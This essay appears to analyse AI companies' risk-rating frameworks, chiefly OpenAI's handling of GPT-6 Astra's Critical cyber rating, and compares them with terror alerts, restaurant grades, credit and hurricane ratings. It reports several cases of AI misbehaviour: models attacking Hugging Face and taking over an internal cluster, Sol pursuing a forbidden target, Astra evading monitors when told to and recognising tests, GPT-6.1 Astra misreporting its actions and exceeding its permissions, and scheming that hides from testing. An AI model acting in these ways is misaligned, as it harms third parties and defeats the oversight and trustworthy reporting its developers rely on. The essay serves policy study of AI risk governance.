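OpenAI had promised to halt development of any Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards, and had expected to revise its framework before any model reached that level. But it did not announce the revision until 11 days after it found that Astra might be Critical, and Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that the work was still in progress. OpenAI then released Astra under the old framework.

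OpenAI didn't fully halt development. Some training and testing of Astra continued in August because that work already met the new security requirements. On August 28, four days before it confirmed the Critical rating, OpenAI restarted the large training run it had been holding back.

One defence is that the promise applied only to models that had reached Critical, and until September 1 OpenAI had said only that it couldn't rule Critical out. That is a fair reading of the promise, but it is less cautious than OpenAI's practice in biology, where it treated a model as High because it couldn't rule High out. A company has more reason to resist such caution when rating a model at the next level could stop its main project.

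OpenAI could also argue that it had specified the safeguards, which is all the rule required before development could resume. On September 1 it said they must robustly prevent attackers from using Astra against hardened systems, and quickly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes on its own. But it gave no pass mark for either requirement, and it published both in the same announcement where it said Astra's safeguards were good enough. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI settled on the standard before or after it saw the evidence.

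The promise still seems to have had some effect. Axios wrote that this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing down one of its own models because of cyber risks. Six months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its unconditional pledge to pause. Without a written rule about Critical models, OpenAI could more easily have treated Astra as another High model with somewhat better scores. In practice, though, the rule was more a strong reason to slow down than the stop OpenAI had described.

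### The case for releasing Astra

OpenAI argued for releasing Astra on the grounds that the public would get very little of the ability that had earned the model its rating. The standard version completed 2.4% of a set of exploit-writing tasks, while the version OpenAI reserves for vetted defenders completed 92%. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that the model was at first limited to defensive tasks such as checking code for flaws.

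OpenAI also had to show that attackers couldn't easily get around these limits. On a set of requests designed to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Separate monitoring systems back up the refusals. Four outside companies tried to break the safeguards and found no method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. OpenAI found some new methods in its own searches and says it took steps to block them.

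To test whether Astra would cause harm without a malicious user, OpenAI gave it some of the hardest tasks from the test involved in the Hugging Face incident and left a tempting but forbidden target nearby. Sol went after the target in 56% of these tests, while Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks from inside OpenAI, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. The company calls Astra its "most aligned model to date".

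Much of this evidence compares Astra with Sol. Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the trick requests, about a fifth of Sol's failure rate. But an attacker who got past Astra's safeguards would have a far more capable assistant, so the total danger could still be greater. The comparison alone can't show whether Astra is safe enough, and OpenAI published no estimate of the remaining risk.

More than a year earlier, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed to another weakness, arguing that tests of a model's behaviour can't provide strong evidence against scheming, in which a model hides harmful aims. Such a model could act on those aims so rarely that it never did so during testing. Astra may also be better than Sol at recognising tests. Its written reasoning showed signs of recognising a test in 8.8% of the simulated programming tasks, compared with 2.6% for Sol. OpenAI adds monitoring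 in case alignment fails, but it has found that Astra can sometimes evade the monitors when told to.

Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to Astra's system card that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The warning is sensible, but it would have been more useful before the release.

### Did ratings give false reassurance before the incident?

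In its first disclosure about the July events, OpenAI (2026) identified two of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. It described a third in the technical report that followed.

| Model | Part in the July events | Cybersecurity rating |
|---|---|---|
| An unnamed research model for internal use | Carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI doesn't appear to have published one |
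| GPT-5.6 Sol | Joined the attack and copied some private data | High |
| Another internal model, from the same family as Astra | Gained control of an OpenAI research cluster on July 19, in a separate test | OpenAI doesn't appear to have published one |
| GPT-6 Astra | None | Critical, from September 1 |

Sol's High rating was a reasonable warning, and it required safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company. But in July the models were being tested, and only a small number of employees used the research model. OpenAI didn't apply the protections it used for customers or the monitors that covered most of its internal programming agents. It later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face's systems.

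OpenAI's rating of Sol was plausible, but the duties that came with it did not cover the place where things went wrong. The rating method is partly responsible. A company chooses safeguards based on a model's rating, but it determines that rating by testing the model with some safeguards switched off to see everything the model can do. A new, stronger model therefore goes through its most dangerous tests before it has a rating. A company could address this by assuming, until testing ends, that every new model is one level higher than the last.

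#### Were the models already Critical?

OpenAI concluded from the incident that agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments". This is close to the second way of meeting the Critical definition, which is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Yet OpenAI continued to describe Sol as High, and called Astra the first model it had designated Critical.

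The ratings may be consistent with the incident, because the research model did most of the work and Sol's agents often reused what other agents had found. OpenAI also said the agents achieved far more by cooperating than any of them might have alone. But this means a rating based on agents working separately could greatly understate what hundreds of them can do together. OpenAI's experts later let Astra use up to 64 helper agents at once, which is more realistic but still less than a tenth of the number that attacked Hugging Face.

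Nothing in OpenAI's accounts suggests that staff ignored warnings because Sol was rated only High. One team noticed the message board and unauthorised internet access in late May. On June 27, after a security alert about a test run, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI blames poor communication between teams and has since clarified who must respond and who can stop a run. It had also concentrated its monitoring on training and internal programming, which it considered riskier than tests.

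Outsiders could more easily have been falsely reassured. OpenAI repeatedly and accurately said that Astra had not been involved in the Hugging Face incident, but someone who read only those statements wouldn't learn that a closely related model had taken control of part of OpenAI's own network a few days later. OpenAI disclosed this in its technical report and explained that the two models were trained differently in the final stages, when much of a model's behaviour takes shape.

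### The model that OpenAI shelved

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company gave safety as the reason. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), the model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within what it was permitted to do and one of whether it reported its own actions accurately.

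None of OpenAI's graded categories measures either of these things. Its ratings for biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement describe what a model *can* do, whereas these tests measured what it *tends* to do. A model can become less honest without getting better at hacking. If GPT-6.1 Astra was about as capable as Astra, which was already on sale, it would have received the same ratings.

The Critical rating may still have helped indirectly. In September OpenAI said that models with Astra's cyber abilities must meet "a very high standard for alignment", so a poor result mattered more for GPT-6.1 Astra than for a weaker model. The loss-of-control tiers in OpenAI's legal framework are closer to what these tests measured, but a model could misreport its work more often without becoming skilled or evasive enough to move up a tier.

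xAI set a graded limit on dishonesty that allowed a model to lie almost half the time on one test. That limit would probably have let GPT-6.1 Astra through, but a stricter one might have stopped it. In practice, a comparison with the previous model on tests outside the rating scale stopped Astra.

*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. If OpenAI had released Astra 6.1, the ratings would have given outsiders no sign that anything was wrong.

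### How outsiders grade the frameworks

These cases come from one company in one unusual summer. For a broader view, researchers have compared what different companies promise.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from December 2025, is the most detailed comparison. Researchers from SaferAI, which studies AI risk management, scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For every score, they quoted the relevant passage and explained their reasoning. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%.

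| Area | Median score | Score if one company adopted the best practice of all 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and judging risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The third column is more telling, because it shows that a company could score three times the median just by copying what its competitors already do. That weakens the possible objection that SaferAI holds a young industry to the standards of much older ones, though the researchers say low scores may be natural at this stage. The gap between the median and what copying could achieve is widest for governance, where companies could also borrow well-tested arrangements from other industries. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described in detail anything like a senior executive responsible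 for risk.

The researchers also found that companies often use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including pausing development. They concluded that the frameworks are more useful for improving a company's own practices than for holding it to account.

SaferAI graded what companies had written, which may differ from what they do. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI adopted monitoring that version 2 didn't require but stopped short of the halt that version 2 described. Anthropic's score of 34% may also no longer apply, because the company loosened its policy in February 2026, after SaferAI had graded it.

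*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* sorts the framework's provisions by whether they require, encourage or merely allow an action. It concludes that the framework leaves OpenAI's chief executive free to deploy dangerous systems. Astra's safeguards don't refute this, because the study covers only what OpenAI has to do, not what it chooses to do.

### The company that sets the line also pays for crossing it

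OpenAI writes the definitions of its levels, runs most of the tests, decides the rating, and bears much of the burden when the rating is high. This could distort its decisions even if everyone involved is honest.

In the earlier example, where a missed danger was 50 times worse than a false alarm, safeguards made sense above a 2% chance of danger. Suppose the company bears the full loss from a false alarm but only a tenth of the harm from a disaster, because the rest falls on other people. For the company, a missed danger is then only 5 times worse than a false alarm, so it gains from adding safeguards only when the chance of danger is above about 17%. If a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, the company would be better off without safeguards that the public would want.

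OpenAI's recent decisions don't fully fit this account. It rated GPT-6.1 Astra Critical when it had grounds to argue for High, and it gave up a product launch by shelving the model. A White House official told Axios that the company had also voluntarily informed the government of the delay.

However, OpenAI made these decisions soon after a serious and very public failure, when it had an unusually strong interest in looking careful. The Critical rating also did less harm to its business than it might have. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first raising the possibility of that rating, and customers can read "Critical" as a sign that a product is powerful as well as dangerous. Keeping a profitable model off the market for a year because of its rating, when nobody was paying attention, would be a much harder test of whether ratings change what developers do.

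California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. That gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to make them vague. SaferAI's researchers point out that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. For example, a breach of OpenAI's promise to halt development "until we have specified" the right safeguards might be hard to prove.

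Independent testers can reduce the conflict of interest, but only if they have enough access. In 2023 OpenAI said that qualified outsiders would audit its scorecards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says the company ignored this commitment. Version 2 of the framework provides for outside testing only when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it. For Astra, the company did publish Irregular's less favourable results along with its own.

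The outside review of the Hugging Face incident was more restricted. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. According to Fortune, OpenAI asked them to look only at events between July 7 and July 13. That period included the attack on Hugging Face, but not the warnings OpenAI had missed in May and June or the day in July when a model related to Astra took over one of the company's own clusters.

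## Have graded ratings helped people decide in other fields?

OpenAI has published graded ratings of its models for only a few years. Other fields have used them for longer, and researchers and official reviewers have studied the results of some of those ratings.

| Rating | Who set it | What followed from a level | How often it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US terror alert, 2002 to 2011 | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting other senior officials | Federal agencies chose their own protective measures, and everyone else decided for themselves | Five rises and five falls nationwide in nine years |
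| Los Angeles restaurant grades, from 1998 | County health inspectors | The restaurant got a grade card for its window, and the county closed it after two scores in a row below 60% | After inspections, about twice a year |
| Credit ratings of mortgage securities before 2008 | Rating agencies paid by the sellers | Investors bought top-rated securities as safe, and sold many that lost that status | Thousands of downgrades from July 2007 |
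| Hurricane categories | The US National Hurricane Center | Nothing fixed, though residents and officials often refer to the category | Every few hours during a storm, if the wind changes |
| Torino scale for asteroids | Astronomers, using calculated orbits | Advice on who should pay attention | Whenever new observations change the odds enough |

### The terror alert that stayed at yellow

Six months after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Bush administration introduced a five-colour scale: green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe). The national level started at yellow and never went lower. The government raised it to orange five times between September 2002 and December 2003, for a total of 93 days. The national level didn't change after January 2004. Later alerts covered single industries, such as banking or public transport. The government used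 red only once, for flights from Britain, for three days in August 2006.

Someone who guessed "yellow" on a random day would therefore have been right about 97% of the time. The national level carried about 0.18 bits of information per day, by the measure applied earlier to OpenAI's ratings. It would have carried 2.3 bits if the five levels had been equally common.

In *Color Bind* (2007), Shapiro and Cohen blame the system's failure on lost trust. The directive that created the scale defined risk as both the probability of an attack and its gravity, but gave no criteria for a high or severe risk. An older federal plan had described in detail what intelligence would trigger each of its alert levels. Without similar criteria, outsiders had to take the government's word that an alert level was justified.

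The government then gave people reasons to distrust its terrorism alerts. In February 2003 it lowered the alert level from orange to yellow, and an anonymous official told the press that this would leave room to raise it when the Iraq war began, without going to red. The government raised it back to orange 18 days later. By August 2004, 38% of likely voters thought the alerts might be politically motivated. Their suspicion was understandable, since terrorism warnings raised the president's approval rating by almost 3% on average.

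#### Who acted on the alerts?

The best evidence on how agencies and states responded to orange alerts comes from *Homeland Security* (2004), a report by GAO, which audits the government for Congress. GAO sent questionnaires about three orange alerts to federal agencies and states, and 26 agencies and 43 states and territories replied. Most of the agencies already ran at high security whatever the colour, so they added few measures, mainly more frequent patrols. States' responses varied more. Both groups said they rarely received specific information about the threat, which made it hard to choose protective measures.

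The public did even less. In 2003 polls that Shapiro and Cohen cite, 73% of people could name the current level, but only 9% had changed their daily routine because of the alerts. Local officials responded less over time. Police in Phoenix worked twelve-hour shifts during the first orange alert but not during later ones.

Nobody knows whether the alerts prevented an attack. None of the orange alerts up to mid-2007 ended because officials had broken up a terrorist cell. But the public can't tell an alert that scared attackers off from a false alarm, because no attack follows either one.

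In 2009 an official task force reviewed the system. The Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009) records that the task force's members split equally on whether to keep colours or any other grades, but agreed that a graded system would need substantial reform. They thought the scale had worked reasonably well for police, state governments and companies, which had made detailed plans for each level, and poorly for the public.

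The task force was especially worried that the level rose more easily than it fell. "The escalators need to run both ways," it wrote in the text published by Security Debrief. It recommended using three levels instead of five and returning automatically to the lowest within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified a longer alert. Officials would then no longer have had to choose to lower the level and take the blame if an attack followed.

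Janet Napolitano, the Secretary of Homeland Security, replaced the colour-coded alerts in April 2011. By then, the level had not changed for nearly five years, staying at orange for aviation and yellow for everything else, The Washington Times (2011) reported. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Coming soon on Facebook and Twitter*, Napolitano complained that the colours didn't show people what the threat was or what to do about it. The new system still graded the threat, as "elevated" or "imminent". But each alert would also summarise the threat, list steps people could take and have an end date, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *The New National Terrorism Advisory System* (2011).

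The new system had the opposite problem. Grossman (2015) found that it had issued no alerts in the four years since it began. This spared people false alarms, but they couldn't tell whether there had been no serious threat or officials had been reluctant to announce one.

### Restaurant grades and the missing health benefit

For years, restaurant grades were the best evidence that a simple rating could improve public health. In January 1998, inspectors in Los Angeles County began giving each restaurant a card with an A for a score of 90 to 100%, a B for 80 to 89% or a C for 70 to 79%. Below 70%, the card showed the score. Some cities in the county required restaurants to display the card immediately, while others made it optional at first.

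*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) combined inspection results, tax records of restaurants' revenue and hospital admissions. Before the grade cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't respond to changes in its hygiene. Where display was compulsory, revenue rose 5.7% for restaurants with an A and 0.7% for those with a B, and fell 1% for those with a C. This gave owners a financial reason to improve hygiene, and inspection scores rose by about 5%.

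But scores might have risen only because inspectors graded more leniently. Jin and Leslie found an unusual number of scores at or just above 90, the lowest score for an A, and took this as a strong sign that the cards had changed how inspectors graded. They used hospital admissions to check whether the kitchens had become cleaner.

Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, and digestive illnesses that people usually catch from food with other digestive illnesses. In 1998, hospital admissions for food-related illnesses fell 13.3% in Los Angeles but rose 3.2% elsewhere in the state, while admissions for other digestive illnesses in Los Angeles rose 2.9%. After adjusting for other differences, they estimated that the cards had cut food-related admissions by about 20%.

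Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world introduced restaurant grades after the finding appeared, and officials or commentators cited it in 61% of the adoption debates that later researchers found. Nobody re-examined it until *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019). That paper extended the hospital admissions data from five years to 26 and added the illnesses that doctors and laboratories must report to the state.

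The longer record showed a huge salmonella outbreak across Southern California in the mid-1990s, mainly from contaminated eggs. The outbreak was fading as Los Angeles introduced its restaurant grade cards. Neighbouring Orange County didn't grade restaurants, yet its salmonella cases fell at least as much.

| Year | Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people, Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
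| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (cards introduced in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues also ran the original analysis as if the other Southern California counties had introduced the cards in 1998. They found an "effect" about as large as the one in Los Angeles, although none of those counties had changed its policy. When they corrected the method and used Southern California for comparison, they no longer found an effect from the cards.

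In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions in Los Angeles had fallen relative to the rest of California. But they accepted that the fall was not statistically significant relative to the rest of Southern California, which is the comparison that matters if the outbreak caused the decline.

The cards may still have improved health. According to an earlier summary of the work by Ho and colleagues, a handful of outbreaks account for most admissions, so a sound study could easily miss even a substantial benefit. Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. The cards probably changed where people ate and how restaurants behaved, but the evidence that fewer people fell ill is weak.

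#### What happens when most restaurants get an A

The grades also became less informative as more restaurants earned an A. According to the Transparency Policy Project, the share of Los Angeles restaurants with an A rose from 58% at the start to 83% in 2003. For a diner who only wants to know whether a restaurant has an A, the information on the card fell from 0.98 bits to 0.66. The rise in A grades is good news if kitchens improved, but not if inspectors became more lenient.

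Ho's *Fudging the Nudge* (2012) examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten places and found that New York's inspectors disagreed too much for the grades to be reliable.

A rating can work better if people notice it. For *Digitizing Disclosure*, researchers worked with San Francisco and the review site Yelp to put hygiene scores on restaurants' pages. Customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. Purchase intentions fell a further 9% when Yelp added a warning that appeared only for restaurants with poor hygiene, and the restaurants that got a warning became less likely to get another. The scores already contained the information in the warning, so part of the benefit came from making poor scores hard to miss.

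### Credit ratings paid for by the seller

Before 2008, banks bundled thousands of home loans into securities and paid agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's to rate them. The highest rating, triple-A, meant that investors were very unlikely to lose money. The agencies typically gave triple-A to 80 to 95% of the value of a bundle of riskier mortgages. Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities between 2000 and 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*.

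These ratings influenced decisions. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a US Senate subcommittee report, found that triple-A ratings made the securities seem safe and helped build a market for them. From July 2007, the two largest agencies cut the vast majority of those ratings to junk, the range for risky debt. The Inquiry Commission's final report in 2011 found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006.

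The agencies were slow to respond to bad news. National Mortgage News reported that in one early round, Moody's downgraded $33.4 billion of securities backed by risky mortgages from 2006 but confirmed triple-A ratings on $258.6 billion, and said it expected the ratings to be more stable from then on. The large downgrades that followed did further damage because so many investors had tied their decisions to the investment-grade cutoff that they sold at the same time. On a single day in January 2008, Standard & Poor's downgraded or put under review more than 8,000 securities. The Senate report says the mass downgrades triggered sales of assets that no longer counted as investment grade.

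#### Did payment distort the ratings?

A credit rating agency that gave low ratings risked losing business to a competitor. From 2002 to 2007, the three largest agencies doubled their combined yearly revenue to more than $6 billion, mostly by rating complex securities. Senator Carl Levin said in a statement released by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that the agencies had let Wall Street influence their analysis and "did it for the money". Inside Mortgage Finance's *Moody's Faulted for Chasing Market Share* (2010) reports that former Moody's analysts told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission much the same, and that Moody's gave its top rating to 9,029 mortgage securities in 2006.

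Securities rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded later, as one would expect if sellers approached several agencies and used the most generous rating. Employees had also seen trouble coming. Banker & Tradesman quotes an internal message from before the mass downgrades that compared the housing market to a hurricane moving slowly up the coast.

Another problem was that the loans failed together when house prices fell. Many of the worst-performing securities were bundles of other mortgage securities, and about three-quarters of their contents came from loans made in 2005 and 2006. Even an honest agency would have rated these securities too highly if it had treated the loan failures as mostly independent, and an agency that earns more by being optimistic has little reason to look for such a mistake. Several AI dangers with a shared cause can also happen at once, as these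 loan failures did.

### Hurricane categories measure wind

The hurricane scale has an independent rater and a measurement that nobody seriously disputes. A storm's category, from 1 to 5, depends only on its highest sustained wind speed. Category 1 begins at 74 miles per hour and Category 5 at 157.

In hurricanes, water kills far more people than wind. A National Hurricane Center study of storms that struck the United States between 1963 and 2012 attributed about nine in ten of the direct deaths to water, mainly storm surge and floods from rain. The amount of water depends on a storm's size and speed, the shape of the coast and the rivers inland, none of which affects its category.

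In September 2018 Hurricane Florence weakened from Category 4 to Category 1 before it reached North Carolina. It then slowed and dropped more than 30 inches of rain in places. Most of the people killed directly by the storm drowned in fresh water. Someone who had planned to evacuate for a Category 4 storm could reasonably have taken the lower rating to mean it was safe to stay.

Some evidence suggests that people misjudge such storms. Robert Meyer and colleagues surveyed coastal residents in 2012 as two storms of fairly low category, Isaac and Sandy, approached, and found that residents tended to think wind was the greatest threat. The survey can't establish that the scale gave them this idea, since most television coverage also shows wind.

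The Hurricane Center once listed typical surge heights for each category, but dropped them around 2010 because they were often wrong. It now issues separate surge warnings. That seems better than combining wind and surge in one number, because people can board up their windows against wind but have to leave to escape a surge.

### The asteroid that briefly reached level 3

The Torino scale runs from 0 to 10. Like a risk matrix, it combines the probability of an event, here an asteroid hitting the Earth, with its severity, measured by the energy of the impact. But astronomers calculate the probability from measured orbits instead of choosing a word for it. An object with at least a 1% chance of hitting is at level 3 if it could cause local destruction, and at level 4 if it is larger and could devastate a region. Levels 8 to 10 are for collisions that are certain, ranked by size.

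Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024 and estimated that it was 40 to 90 metres across. In late January 2025 its chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 passed 1%, which put it at level 3 on the Torino scale. The chance peaked at 3.1% on February 18. Within a week the chance had fallen close to zero, and the rating had dropped to 0.

The rise and fall were a normal result of better measurement, though they look like a false alarm. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross a line 1.3 million kilometres long, that every point is equally likely, and that the Earth covers 13,000 kilometres of it. The chance of a hit is 1%. New observations shorten the possible stretch to 420,000 kilometres, with the Earth still on it, so the chance rises to 3.1%. Further observations shorten the stretch until it no longer includes the Earth, and the chance falls to zero. The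 asteroid was always going to miss, but each rating was right given what astronomers knew at the time.

The scale's description of level 3 already said that new observations would most likely bring the rating down to 0. It also suggested that the public and officials should pay attention if the possible impact was less than ten years away, as this one was. An international warning network formally notified space agencies when the chance of impact reached the same 1% threshold.

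One weakness was that the rating didn't change while the chance of impact tripled, because level 3 covers everything from 1% to almost certain impact. Astronomers also published the percentage, so this probably misled few people. The episode also doesn't show that the rating improved anyone's decisions, because the danger disappeared before anyone had to make a costly one.

### How AI ratings compare

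These cases suggest four conditions under which ratings help. The conditions are tentative because the cases differ in many ways at once and only the restaurant studies had a comparison group.

#### An action for each level

The terror alert worked best for police forces and companies that had written plans for each colour, and worst for the public, who had no plans. Los Angeles restaurants with very low scores faced closure, and diners could go elsewhere.

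AI ratings meet this condition fairly well inside the company, where a High rating requires safeguards, but barely meet it outside. A hospital or city government that hears of a Critical rating in cybersecurity has no agreed list of steps to take, such as installing updates faster or checking its backups. Shapiro and Cohen proposed that the federal government negotiate such lists with states and companies before it issued any alert, and AI developers or governments could do the same for new rating levels.

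#### A rating that varies

Americans learned very little from the color-coded terrorism alert level because it was nearly always yellow. OpenAI's persuasion ratings were uninformative for the same reason: they hardly varied. Its cybersecurity ratings have been more informative, ranging from Low to Critical.

The task force's idea of an automatic return to a lower level doesn't transfer directly to AI, because a model doesn't lose its abilities the way a terrorist plot can collapse. For AI, low ratings ought to expire instead. A finding that a model was below High in January may be wrong by December, once people have learned to get more out of it. A developer could give each low rating an end date and test the model again before then.

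#### A rater independent of the rated party

Most AI developers rate their own models, a more direct conflict of interest than credit rating agencies had. Moody's at least relied on a reputation for accuracy to sell its ratings. But a credit agency gained nothing from giving a low rating, while an AI developer may rate its models cautiously because it fears causing a disaster and being sued for it.

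Independence isn't enough either. Los Angeles restaurant inspectors worked for the county, yet their scores clustered at the cutoff for an A. An outside tester who depends on a developer for access, or who doesn't want to stop a launch over a marginal result, might be generous in the same way. One could check for this by comparing the number of models that score just under a threshold with the number just over it, but the check would be less reliable than it is for restaurants because there are far fewer frontier models.

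#### A scale that measures what does the harm

Capability is a little like wind speed in that it is easier to measure than the danger itself but causes only part of the harm. Honesty tests, which led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, provide a warning that no capability level includes, much as a storm surge warning is separate from the hurricane category.

A rating can also change the behaviour of those it rates. In an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), Phillip Leslie warned that health insurers might adjust their behaviour to get the best grade even if the grade used the wrong criteria. A restaurant that cleans its kitchen to pass an inspection still ends up with a clean kitchen, but a developer that trains a model to refuse the kinds of request in a test may not make it refuse the requests attackers send.

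### No record of catastrophes

In most of these fields, people eventually found out how good the ratings were. Thousands of mortgages defaulted within a few years, and hurricanes come every season. After the financial crisis, the Senate subcommittee suggested that regulators rank credit rating agencies by the accuracy of their ratings, which is possible only with many outcomes to count.

There is no such count for AI catastrophes. Suppose a model rated High raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.3%. Over ten years, the chance of seeing no catastrophe is 99% without the model and 97% with it. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be almost as likely if the rating was right as if the model was harmless. Even in Los Angeles, where researchers had hundreds of hospital admissions a year and a neighbouring county for comparison, it took them 16 years to discover that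 a famous result was doubtful.

The terror alert is the closest match in this respect, but the Torino scale suggests a partial solution. Astronomers have never had a chance to test a level 8 rating, but they can predict where an asteroid will appear next week and then look. AI developers could make similar predictions about the steps that lead to a catastrophe. Before releasing a model, they could predict how many serious jailbreaks outsiders will find in six months, or how well novices will do in a laboratory trial with the model's help, and later publish the results. If the predictions were regularly too optimistic, outsiders would have a reason to distrust the ratings based on them. Accurate predictions would be weaker evidence for the ratings than they are in astronomy, because an asteroid follows the same physics next week as in 2032, while nobody knows whether the last steps to an AI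 catastrophe would resemble the earlier ones.

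## Would numbers or written risk reports inform better than levels?

A prediction that something "probably won't happen" is hard to check afterwards. A prediction of 10% is easier to check, at least if the forecaster has made many others. Campos wanted AI developers to publish such numbers, and Anthropic now publishes long written arguments about its models. Either could replace a level, but the written arguments still depend on how readers understand words like "unlikely".

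### What readers make of "very likely"

The best evidence on this comes from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses seven standard phrases for likelihood and gives each a probability range. For example, "unlikely" means below 33%, and "very likely" means above 90%.

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a 2014 study by Budescu and three other researchers. Almost 11,000 people in 24 countries, using 17 languages, read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability each was meant to convey, with lower and upper bounds. One randomly chosen group saw the probability phrases as they appear in the reports, along with the IPCC's table converting them to numerical ranges. The other group saw the range beside each phrase, as in "very likely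 (greater than 90%)".

| Phrase | Official range | Estimates within the range, phrase and separate table | Estimates within the range, numbers beside the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | Above 90% | 19% | 37% |

In every sample, people's estimates were closer to 50% than the scientists intended. They read "very likely" as less likely than the scientists meant, and "very unlikely" as more likely. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that, overall, 27% of readings matched the official meanings, compared with 40% when people saw the numbers.

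Adding the numbers helped most with the two extreme phrases. It also helped readers distinguish the phrases and brought interpretations in different languages closer together, which is useful because the phrases don't translate well. *Lost in translation?*, which compared the British and Chinese public, found that Chinese readers' interpretations were much further from the official meanings than British readers' were.

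But most people gave an estimate outside the range printed in front of them. Some may have given their own opinion of the climate instead of their reading of the sentence. According to FERN, one of the researchers said that people let their opinions colour their perceptions.

Budescu also blames the panel's definitions, because people ordinarily use "very likely" for probabilities well below 90%. He and other colleagues worked out new ranges from how Americans said they used the phrases, then applied them to the British and Australian answers. About 40% of the answers fell within the new ranges, compared with 26% for the official ones. He recommends changing the ranges and always printing them beside the phrase. He would also let authors narrow a range when they have good evidence, as in "likely (65% to 75%)".

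IPCC authors disagreed about whether to act on the study. One told Verma, Howgego and Padma that the panel should consider it carefully. Another saw no reason to change the current phrases, saying that policymakers from 195 countries had understood them and none had seriously objected. The lack of objections is weak evidence that they understood, since people who misread a phrase usually don't know it, a problem Budescu calls "an illusion of communication".

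These experiments are more relevant to Anthropic's phrase "very low risk" than to OpenAI's High, which describes an ability rather than a probability. Misreadings may also be larger for AI risk. Someone who reads "very unlikely" as 25% when the author meant 5% is wrong by a factor of five, but a "very low" risk of catastrophe could mean 1 in 100 to one reader and 1 in 100,000 to another. The study didn't test probabilities that small, but if readings of them also drift towards 50%, the words will tend to alarm people more than intended.

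### Rating confidence separately

The IPCC also rates confidence, on a scale from very low to very high. Likelihood is the probability of an outcome, while confidence depends on the amount, quality and consistency of the evidence for a finding, and on how far experts agree.

Anyone can say with very high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing on heads. Someone might also say 50% for a badly bent coin that nobody has tossed, but with low confidence, because ten tosses could change the estimate a lot. A decision-maker should treat the two estimates differently, since it may be worth testing the bent coin first.

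AI ratings seldom separate likelihood from confidence, and in August 2026 this made one of Anthropic's ratings confusing. The company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as reported in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", but it had become less sure of them after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Someone who saw only the two labels would conclude instead that Anthropic had found its models to be more dangerous. On the IPCC's system, Anthropic could have kept "very low" and reduced its confidence from, say, high to medium.

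Anthropic's choice is defensible, because doubt about an argument can increase expected harm. Suppose the risk is 0.1% if the company's argument is right and 5% if it is wrong. A company that is 98% sure of the argument should put the risk at about 0.2%:

(0.98 × 0.1%) + (0.02 × 5%) = 0.2%

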